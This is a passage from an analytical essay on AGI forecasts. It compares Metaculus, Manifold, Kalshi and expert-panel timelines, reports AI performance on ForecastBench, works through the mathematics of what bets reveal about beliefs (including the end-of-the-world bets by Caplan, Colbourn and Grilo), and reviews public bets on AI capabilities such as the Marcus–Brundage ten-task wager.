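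The critic also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. People who expected less than this had no option that described their view. The author replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match. That is true, but the label may have led them to think of a lot of progress as normal. The objection now looks weaker for programming, where METR's time horizons have passed 24 hours, than for household robots.

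The correction affects how people can use the panel's later work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on risk, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. To combine these into one overall forecast, readers would also need the risk under moderate progress and the probability of each scenario. They can't use the 23% figure as the probability of rapid progress.

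### AGI forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Anyone can forecast AGI on Metaculus, which awards points for accuracy, or on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets where people trade with real money. A contract that trades at 26 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of roughly 26%. The table gives recent forecasts from all four platforms, with the expert panel for comparison.

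| Source | Date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Mid-2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including maths exam questions and a video game | Median September 2027; middle half of the distribution September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Mid-2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
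| Manifold | Late 2025 | AGI arrives | Even odds of before or after 2036 |
| Kalshi | About April 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | Late 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI during 2026 | 11% to 15% |
| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes good professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |

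The late-2025 figures come from The Information. Kalshi's later odds come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where people can trade on the same market.

Resolution criteria explain some of the spread. The two Metaculus questions each have nearly 2,000 forecasters, and the median is about three years later on the one with harder tests. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts depend on what a company says. OpenAI could announce AGI early for publicity, or build it and avoid the word. Kalshi's rule requires OpenAI to announce that it has attained AGI, so a trader would have to guess whether the OpenAI president's remark in September 2026 that "we're there" is enough. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had a much vaguer test, a publicly announced system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". In early 2025, traders on questions with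 this wording gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028.

Some of the differences have other causes. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI uses the same criteria, but has shown an expected date of early 2036. An expected date is an average, so a few very late possibilities can pull it well past the median. For example, if 2027, 2029, 2031, 2037 and 2061 are equally likely, the median is 2031 but the average is 2037. The copy also had only a couple of dozen traders, so it is weak evidence of what Manifold's users in general think.

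Differences in criteria don't explain the expert panel's late date very well either. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, while the Metaculus question on general AI requires a robot to assemble a model car, so in that respect the panel's version should arrive sooner. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since AI must do well in every office profession and then convince most of the panel. But a gap of about twenty years probably also reflects disagreement about AI itself between the panel and the people who choose to forecast on Metaculus. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same definition and have the same information.

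The crowd's forecasts also change quickly. The Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030 in an early-2025 copy of the question and April 2033 in Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026. By the middle of 2026 it had moved more than two years earlier, to November 2030.

Forecasters sometimes expect AI milestones too early, as with the question about weakly general AI. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the median forecast was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The question was still open after that date. A median should come too early half the time, so this doesn't prove that the 2023 forecast was bad. The delay may also have more to do with the tests than with AI, because a single system has to pass all of them, including exploring every room of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and AI companies have little commercial reason to try.

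Metaculus also has questions about what AGI would do to the economy. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with the middle half of the distribution between 3.4% and 11.6%. Growth of 7.4% would double the world economy in about ten years. But only 35 people had answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the question on the date of general AI. The step from AGI to transformative AI has received far less attention than the step from current systems to AGI.

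### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now make many of these forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, scored slightly better than the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

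Progress here was also faster than forecasters expected. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median date for AI beating the benchmark's human score is 2028 among LEAP superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI reached a statistical tie with that score well before either date, though a tie falls short of beating it.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that the tie means much. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the humans left two years ago. The institute agrees that the estimate gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Most systems also fail to beat a simple baseline, the market price. Of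 527 entries on the platform questions, 437 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been shown.

Live competitions provide more direct evidence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. The author works with a company that entered one of these agents, but describes the results as closer to an exhibition than a strict contest.

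Conditional questions matter more than ordinary ones for forecasting transformative AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. A chain like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's consists almost entirely of conditional questions, so a good ForecastBench score is limited evidence that a system could estimate its ten probabilities well.

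Conditional forecasts are hard to test in the real world because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the results with an AI system's forecasts.

Forecasts made by AI systems also seem to underestimate AI. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, but it solved one within months.

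## What a bet reveals about a belief

Survey respondents lose nothing by giving a careless probability, and Metaculus forecasters lose only points for a poor forecast. Supporters of betting argue that people think harder when they could lose money, and that the odds they accept show what they really believe. The odds put a limit on each side's belief, but often a very loose one. The limit also moves if money would be worth less after the event, or if the loser might not pay.

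### The break-even probability

Suppose someone risks an amount a to win an amount b if an event happens. If they think the event has probability p, their average gain is:

p × b − (1 − p) × a

If a bettor risks a dollars to win b dollars and believes they will win with probability p, their expected gain is positive when p is greater than a / (a + b), the break-even probability. In an August 2026 bet on American economic growth, one side risked $1 for every $4 it could win, so its break-even probability was 1/5, or 20%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the bet's terms, calls this the implied probability.

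When the odds of a bet imply a 20% probability, probably neither bettor believes exactly 20%. The person betting that the event will happen should think it is more than 20% likely, and their opponent should think it is less likely than that. The bet shows that 20% lies between their two beliefs, but not how far apart they are. The first person could believe 21% or 95%, and the second 19% or one in a million.

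More offers would narrow the range. If the first person would also accept 2:1, where the break-even probability is 33%, but would refuse even odds, their belief is probably between 33% and 50%. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability as the single price at which they would take either side of a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that there may be no such price. For example, someone might pay up to 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, sell one for 40 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Two people arranging a public bet have little reason to narrow the range this way, because they can stop at the first odds they both accept.

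### If money is worth less after transformative AI

The formula assumes that a dollar is equally useful whether or not the event happens. That is reasonable for a bet on football but not on transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives, the winner might be dead, or most goods might be so cheap that an extra $40,000 hardly matters.

Let m be the value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with its value if it doesn't. The bet is now worth taking if:

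p × m × b > (1 − p) × a

which means that p must be greater than a / (a + m × b). The table shows how this changes the 20% break-even probability of a 4:1 bet.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (m) | Break-even probability at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0 | No probability is high enough |

Someone who expects money to keep only a quarter of its value therefore needs to think transformative AI is more than 50% likely before taking the bet. The last row has a real example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man in Britain placed a bet during a solar eclipse in August 1999 that would have paid him £1 million if the world ended.

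More offers on the same event can't fix this. The condition is equivalent to m × p / (1 − p) > a / b, so the bettor's choices depend only on the product of m and the odds they give the event. Someone who barely accepts 4:1 might give the event a 20% chance and expect money to keep its value if it happens, or give it a 50% chance and expect money to lose three-quarters of its value. Either way, they would accept and reject the same offers.

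The two sides may also have different values of m. Suppose a believer thinks transformative AI is 40% likely and would cut the value of money to a quarter, while a sceptic thinks it is 10% likely and would leave money as useful as it is now. At 4:1 the believer refuses, even though the break-even probability calculated from the odds alone is only 20%. At 7:1 both accept. An observer who knew only the odds would calculate a break-even probability of 12.5% and might conclude that the believer's own probability was only slightly higher.

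The value of m can also be above 1. A programmer who expects AI to take their job would need money most if that happened, so they might bet on AI as insurance. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to them after losing the job, they should accept 4:1 odds at any probability above 7.7%. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), the economist Noah Smith argues more generally that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns.

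One writer has proposed that people who fear AI use this effect deliberately, by betting that governments will pass protective policies such as a ban on new data centres. They would then win money in the worlds where they expect to live long enough to use it. If a contract that pays $1 if the ban passes costs 10 cents, and money is worth twice as much to them in that case, they should buy at any probability above about 5%. But if many of them did this, the price would overstate the chance of a ban. It is also unclear which policies would make money more useful, since a very good one might leave little for a worried donor to fund.

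Delay distorts prices too, even for events that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a contract settles in four years on a platform that pays no interest. A trader who is certain that the event won't happen, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay at most 85 cents for a "no" contract that pays $1 at settlement. The price of "yes" could therefore stay as high as 15 cents without giving sceptics a reason to bet against it.

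### Bets on the end of the world

Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so in a bet on it, the optimist has to pay first. The pessimist repays a larger sum if people are still alive on an agreed date.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. As Caplan (2017) describes it, he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, but survivors in mine shafts do not count.

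In April 2026 Caplan agreed the same terms with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). Colbourn had already made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had moved from AI safety to animal welfare. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if any of them are alive at the end of 2027 (Grilo, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, 2024).

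In all three bets the pessimist receives some money now and repays twice as much, after inflation, if humanity survives. If the pessimist discounts future money at a rate r a year above inflation, and the bet lasts T years, it pays when the probability of extinction is greater than:

1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

Caplan's second bet lasts about 3.7 years. Over that time, a 5% discount rate compounds to a factor of about 1.20 (1.05^3.7), so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.60, or 40%. The table compares the three bets. The interest rate is the rate above inflation that the pessimist pays if everyone survives.

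| Bet | Length | Real interest rate | Break-even extinction risk, 2% discount rate | Break-even extinction risk, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |

The first bet is very weak evidence of what either bettor believed about extinction. A person who discounts the future at more than 5.5% would accept Yudkowsky's side even if they were certain that humanity would survive, and Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on Trump's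 election, while Caplan kept winning, and that he thought it would be funny to exploit this by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival.

Colbourn's bets are more demanding, and his stated views roughly fit them. In 2024 he thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. He gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, above the 40% that the bet requires at a 5% discount rate.

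But he had other reasons to accept. He thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same amount in 2028. If so, the bet was worth taking even with no risk of extinction. He also hoped that if the world survived, his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, would more than double, which would be enough on its own to cover the repayment.

Grilo's acceptance reveals even less about his own belief. He calculated that he needed a 60% chance of payment to match the 5% real return he expected from shares, and he expected to get about 90% of the money. He estimated the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but if the 10% shortfall came entirely from the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay, he would still have gained from the bet at any extinction risk below 33%.

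### Could the pessimist borrow more cheaply?

Commenting on Caplan's 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the world ends. If Colbourn could borrow at less than 21% above inflation, a loan would be better for him than the bet, because he would owe less if people survived and would still repay nothing if everyone died.

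A commenter on Grilo's post estimated that Colbourn could borrow the €10,000 and repay about €15,000 four years later. With 3% inflation, the bet will cost him about €22,300. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans secured on cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but he worried that the rate might rise above 15%. Even if the rate were 15% throughout, he would owe only about €16,700.

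The comparison isn't quite fair, because those loans require collateral and the bet didn't. Early money helps a pessimist only if they can spend it or give it away, and someone who receives €10,000 but has to lock up €20,000 has less to spend than before. Without collateral, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to keep or earn enough money to repay a debt that the pessimist doesn't expect to fall due. The right comparison for Colbourn is an unsecured personal loan, which he may have been unable to get.

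For most people, though, the objection seems correct. It even applies to the much cheaper bet from 2017. One commenter calculated that a 13-year loan at 6% would have left Yudkowsky owing $213, slightly more than the $200 he owes Caplan. But the commenter left out the inflation adjustment. If prices rise by 3% a year, the $200 becomes about $294, so the loan is cheaper. A pessimist may therefore turn down a bet like this because a bank offers better terms.

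Caplan makes a related argument that pessimists, if they were serious, would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. This is a fair challenge to somebody who thinks extinction by 2030 is 90% likely, but a much weaker one to somebody who thinks it is 20% likely. If the second person borrows $1,000 for 3.7 years at 6% above inflation, they will owe $1,241 in today's money if the world survives. Their expected repayment is 80% of that, or $993, so they gain $7 on average and will probably have a debt to repay in 2030.

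### Conditions in the terms of a bet

A commenter named Ted Sanders, who presumably later co-wrote the ten-step forecast, pointed out in 2017 that Caplan's bet combined three events. The world had to survive, real interest rates had to stay low, and both parties or their heirs had to remember the bet and bother to settle it. He thought the last mattered most. A bet, like a forecast, can therefore contain unstated steps, and anyone who reads a probability straight from the odds treats those steps as certain.

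The risk of non-payment may also depend on the event. Colbourn might still expect doom when his payment to Grilo is due, and decide that the money would do more good if he spent it on prevention. Grilo considered this and thought Colbourn would pay. Colbourn says he values his reputation more than the stakes. He looked into offering his house as security, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Another donor tried to reduce the risk with a written deed for a conditional gift and two repayments, the first due in July 2026.

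Payment can be uncertain for the other side too. In January 2025 Grilo offered people with short timelines an even bet of $10,000, described by Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. He would pay if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other person would pay if it had not resolved. Grilo gave a formula for the believer's expected profit as a share of the stake:

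P(win) × P(Grilo pays if superintelligence arrives) − P(lose) × P(believer pays if it doesn't)

If the believer has a 60% chance of winning and would always pay after losing, but Grilo would pay only 80% of the time, the believer's expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake, or $800. The chance that Grilo pays has the same effect as m in the earlier formula, and here it raises the break-even probability from 50% to 56%.

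This formula still treats some steps as certain. The Metaculus question is about how long superintelligence will take to follow "weak" AGI, so one reader worried that a dispute about the weaker system could make the result ambiguous even if superintelligence had clearly arrived. Grilo replied that the bet was neutral because no money would change hands in that case. But the problem is most likely to come up once somebody claims to have built superintelligence, so cancelling the bet would mostly take away wins from the believer. And if Metaculus closed down, or took until 2029 to decide, the believer would have to pay under a literal reading of the terms.

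Suppose that, if superintelligence arrives in time, the question has an 80% chance of resolving clearly by the deadline, a 10% chance of resolving ambiguously and a 10% chance of still being open. If Grilo pays 80% of the time when he loses, the believer gains on average only if superintelligence is more than 65% likely. These figures are invented, but none is extreme, and together they raise the break-even probability by 15 percentage points.

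Even experienced bettors leave things out of their terms. In late 2016 Caplan bet a reader $350 against $100 that Trump would take office and not leave it through resignation or removal. Econlib (2017) reports that Caplan reread the terms and noticed they didn't mention death in office, a real possibility for a man of 70. The reader agreed to add it. The change helped the reader, because under the original wording Caplan could have claimed a win on a technicality if Trump had died in office.

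The terms can also give one person control of the result. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan writes that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if certain dramatic economic changes are plausible by the end of 2044 "according to Bryan Caplan". Karnofsky therefore needs the event to happen and Caplan to admit it. The 2026 growth bet is more carefully specified. It uses an official data series, counts only humans in the population, and goes to an arbiter if the government abandons the series. But neither side has set any money aside, so payment still depends on honour and reputation.

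### A tax on empty talk, or a measure of wealth and publicity

The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". In *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, he explains that the tax should reduce bullshit as well as punish it, because people think more carefully before making a claim they might have to bet on. Caplan, writing for Econlib, adds that bets force people to replace vague language with specific claims and build a public record.

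Discussing a possible bet seems to make claims clearer, even for people who never agree on one. The reader who examined Grilo's offer found an ambiguity that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until 2028. But people can get the same benefit by writing resolution criteria together without betting. The claim that bets reveal beliefs needs more support.

Smith showed that even a pair of real bets may reveal nothing about what the bettor believes. *Betting odds* (2015) describes his example, in which one person gave him 50-to-1 odds that inflation would go over 5%, and he gave somebody else 25-to-1 odds on the same event. With $1 stakes, Smith would win $50 and pay out $25 if inflation passed 5%. Otherwise he would lose $1 and win $1. He couldn't lose money overall, so the bets made sense whatever he thought about inflation. Tabarrok accepts the example but considers it unusual, since most personal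 bets are too specific for anyone to find an offsetting one.

In Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen objected to the expectation that scholars should bet. He feared it would become a tax on ideas, and argued that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan answered in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can work out a person's opinions from their investments. Most people follow simple rules and rarely change their portfolios, even when they change their minds. They think about AI far more directly when asked to bet on it.

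Caplan seems right about ordinary investors. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may own the same index fund as a colleague who expects it in 2080. As Caplan points out in another Econlib post, the market may also already expect AGI by 2030, so the first investor could have no reason to buy AI shares but a good reason to bet against a sceptic. Still, this shows only that a bet is better evidence of someone's beliefs than a portfolio is.

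Wealth and risk aversion affect who accepts a bet. A common way to model risk aversion is to assume that every doubling of a person's wealth brings them the same benefit. The table uses this assumption to show what each side would have to believe to accept a bet of $10,000 against $40,000.

| Bettor's wealth | Believer accepts if the event is | Sceptic accepts if the event is |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | more than 27.5% likely | less than 10.2% likely |
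| $1 million | more than 20.4% likely | less than 19.6% likely |

Suppose two people have $50,000 each, and one gives the event a 25% chance while the other gives it 12%. Both would refuse the bet, even though one thinks the event is about twice as likely, while two millionaires with those same beliefs would both accept it. Smaller stakes would reduce the effect of wealth, but then many people wouldn't bother to bet.

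Sumner wrote for Econlib in December 2024 that he had thought Trump had a 75% chance of winning that year's election, when markets gave about 60% to 65%, but hadn't bet. A small win wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account. A large bet would have needed his wife's agreement, and if he bet with a stranger, he could be sure that he would pay if he lost but not that the stranger would. It would have been wrong to infer from his not betting that he didn't believe his 75% estimate.

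Publicity can have the opposite effect and make people accept bets that are bad for them financially. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he wanted to show how serious he was about the danger from AI. He would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to advance faster, because that would have made the point better. One commenter thought bets like this were slightly harmful, because readers take them as evidence about probabilities when the bettor expects attention for a cause to make up for the loss. Another was sceptical of public bets in general and would be more impressed by large, repeated winnings in an anonymous market.

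Caplan had won 21 bets in a row by the time of one of his Econlib posts, but he chose the questions and the opponents. Sumner, who admires the record, thought many of those opponents had taken foolish positions. Beating them shows that Caplan is good at spotting overconfidence, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence about his judgement on questions where well-informed people disagree.

Grilo wrote to several prominent people who worry about AI, proposing bets like his $10,000 offer, and none had accepted. He thought the more likely explanation was that people don't really believe in short timelines. One reader who expects superintelligence to be bad news gave the simpler reason that he would probably be dead if he won. This reader suggested that Grilo pay $10,000 at the start instead. He would not agree to repay $20,000 four years later, which is 19% a year above inflation, but he would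 start to consider $15,000, or about 11%.

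## Bets on what AI systems can do

In most public bets on AI capabilities, a believer and a sceptic agree on tests that AI can't yet pass, and the believer bets that AI will pass them by a deadline. The table lists five of these bets. The break-even probabilities depend only on the stakes.

| Believer and sceptic | What has to happen | Believer's stake | Break-even | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
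| Tomás B. and Barnett/Besiroglu, April 2022 | AI meets at least two of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | $500 to win $500 | 50% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Nathan Helm-Burger and Barnett/Besiroglu, April 2022 | The same by 1 January 2030 | $1,500 to win $500 | 75% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Matthew Barnett and Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | AI gets A's on five of six economics exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 to win $500 | 50% | Apparently unsettled |
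| Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus, December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 to win $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Tamay Besiroglu and Daniel Litt, March 2025 | AI writes papers good enough for a top mathematics journal by 2030 | $250 to win $750 | 25% | Sceptic conceded in August 2026 |

Barnett and Besiroglu, two AI researchers, appear on both sides because they changed their minds after 2022.

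### Seven milestones from 2022

In April 2022 an online post put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities in three to seven years at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this estimate greatly overstated. They offered to bet that AI would meet at most one of seven milestones by the deadline. The table shows what Barnett thought of each milestone later that year and whether AI had met it by the first deadline.

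| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | Too easy, since guessing alone scores 25% | Probably |
| A training run using over 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no real insight | Yes |
| Over 80% on competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Wrong programs can pass its tests | Probably |
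| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than people had said | Yes |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at nearly human speed | Still hard | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not very far for a human driver | No |

The MATH and Olympiad results were enough to decide the bet. The other two benchmark results are less certain because of the bet's exact terms. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, but the bet required more than 80% on each of MMLU's 57 tasks.

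Barnett always thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. After Minerva did so well on MATH in mid-2022, Barnett lowered his estimates of their chances to exactly the break-even probabilities, which were 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one.

Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded the problems, he found that ordinary software could solve some of them. The previous record had also come from a version of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. He concluded that the benchmark was surprisingly easy rather than that language models were surprisingly good at maths. Helm-Burger's side could fairly reply that this was still evidence that existing models had abilities Barnett hadn't known about.

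By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he was shocked by his poor reasoning about almost every milestone. He conceded on 16 March 2023, 11 months after making the offer. He didn't think he had technically lost yet, but a win would probably have depended on a technicality, and he wasn't interested in winning that way. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. A Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, stayed open after they both conceded and gave them an 8% chance in early 2025.

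Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken the bet, and one reader wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Barnett thought most people hadn't realised how weak the benchmarks were. Another possible taker wanted to cancel the bet if AI companies deliberately slowed down. When it emerged that OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, he couldn't decide whether that would count as a deliberate slowdown.

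The bet also didn't directly contradict the post that prompted it, because someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could sensibly refuse a bet that required 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took the 30% seriously should give them a much higher probability. He said he would be baffled if AGI were close while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve maths word problems.

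The original poster disagreed, arguing that a system could be extremely good at software engineering while understanding the physical world not much better than AI did in 2022. He has turned out to be more right than Barnett about the order in which abilities would arrive, but that doesn't show that such a system would be as dangerous as he feared.

### Six economics exams

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics exam, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and bet Barnett that AI would still not be getting consistent A's six years later.

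By the deadline, Caplan must give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an exam if it was flawed or if Caplan graded it unfairly.

Barnett paid his $500 at the start, which makes the bet worse for him than even odds. At 5% interest, $500 grows to $670 in six years. If he receives $1,000 at the deadline for winning (his stake plus Caplan's), he needs more than a 67% chance of success to come out ahead on average. He also loses the $500 if either man dies or becomes unable to comply.

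Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, AI would get at least five A's on six exams only 11% of the time.

Caplan had expected to win easily, but three months later he put his chance of winning at 10–15%, though he refused to concede. If AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, it would fall short of five A's about 11% of the time, which roughly matches his estimate.

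A single exam was not conclusive, because GPT-4 could have missed an A through bad luck or a strict grader. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran the test separately and gave GPT-4 66, only six points above the minimum for an A. He graded a question about the minimum wage much more harshly than Caplan, giving it 8 out of 20 to Caplan's 17. On another question, GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's test and "false" in Caplan's.

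Caplan also wondered whether his earlier blog post, which included the answers, had ended up in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him it hadn't. In April he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, and he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it had beaten every student.

The bet apparently remains unsettled. Models have improved so much since 2023 that Barnett would very probably win if Caplan ran the test now. Until he does, the bet doesn't count as a loss, so Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still described Caplan as undefeated in March 2024, a year after he had given himself at most a 15% chance of winning it.

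Some of Caplan's readers doubted that exam results would mean much for the economy. One said he would rather have bet on something with clear commercial value, such as marketing copy or film scripts. Another criticised Caplan's use of base rates, arguing that predicting every new technology will disappoint may be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

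On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on AI's performance at ten tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| Task | Does it look met in December 2026? |
|---|---|
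| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Probably |
| Do much the same for a new novel | Probably |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts | Probably |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably |
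| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably |

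These verdicts are only informal estimates, since a panel of judges will decide. Reliability matters a lot for several tasks. For example, a single invented case could ruin a legal brief. For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage later suggested testing the system on 20 papers from different fields and requiring success on all 20. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of passing that test if its failures were independent.

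AI can clearly write enough code. Zvi's *AI #169* reports a complete rewrite of the programming tool Bun, over a million lines long, in nine days. But rewriting a program is easier than building one from a non-expert's description, because the old program shows what the new one should do. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes AI agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler, though not perfectly. It also reports that, of 19 software tasks that take people over eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete some projects worth years of human work half the time, but would reach 90% reliability only on work that takes people hours or days. "Bug-free" is a demanding standard even for human programmers, so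 the result may depend on how literally the judges read it.

The evidence on games conflicts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that AI struggled to improve at a complex board game through experience. Yet GPT-6 Astra, with the right software around it, later scored almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar puzzle games. Neither test covers "almost any" commercial video game.

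AI has done far more in mathematics than most people expected. The judges will have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help is allowed.

Creative writing is probably Brundage's biggest problem. *hurtling through 2026* included a forecast that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into an excellent text adventure with ten hours of play, or an equally good visual novel. In August 2026, the AI models used to grade the forecasts all marked this one as clearly unfulfilled. Even a prize might not settle whether AI can write well, since Zvi dismissed one formerly prestigious literary award as "fake slop".

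If AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage wins only if it succeeds at all eight other tasks. If those tasks were independent and each 90% likely, he would win only 43% of the time. He needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, which would require each task to be about 98.8% likely. Success on the tasks is correlated, though, which helps him, because a model good enough for the hardest one will probably manage most of the others.

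The terms also help him. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with, for instance, $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A single system doesn't have to do every task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

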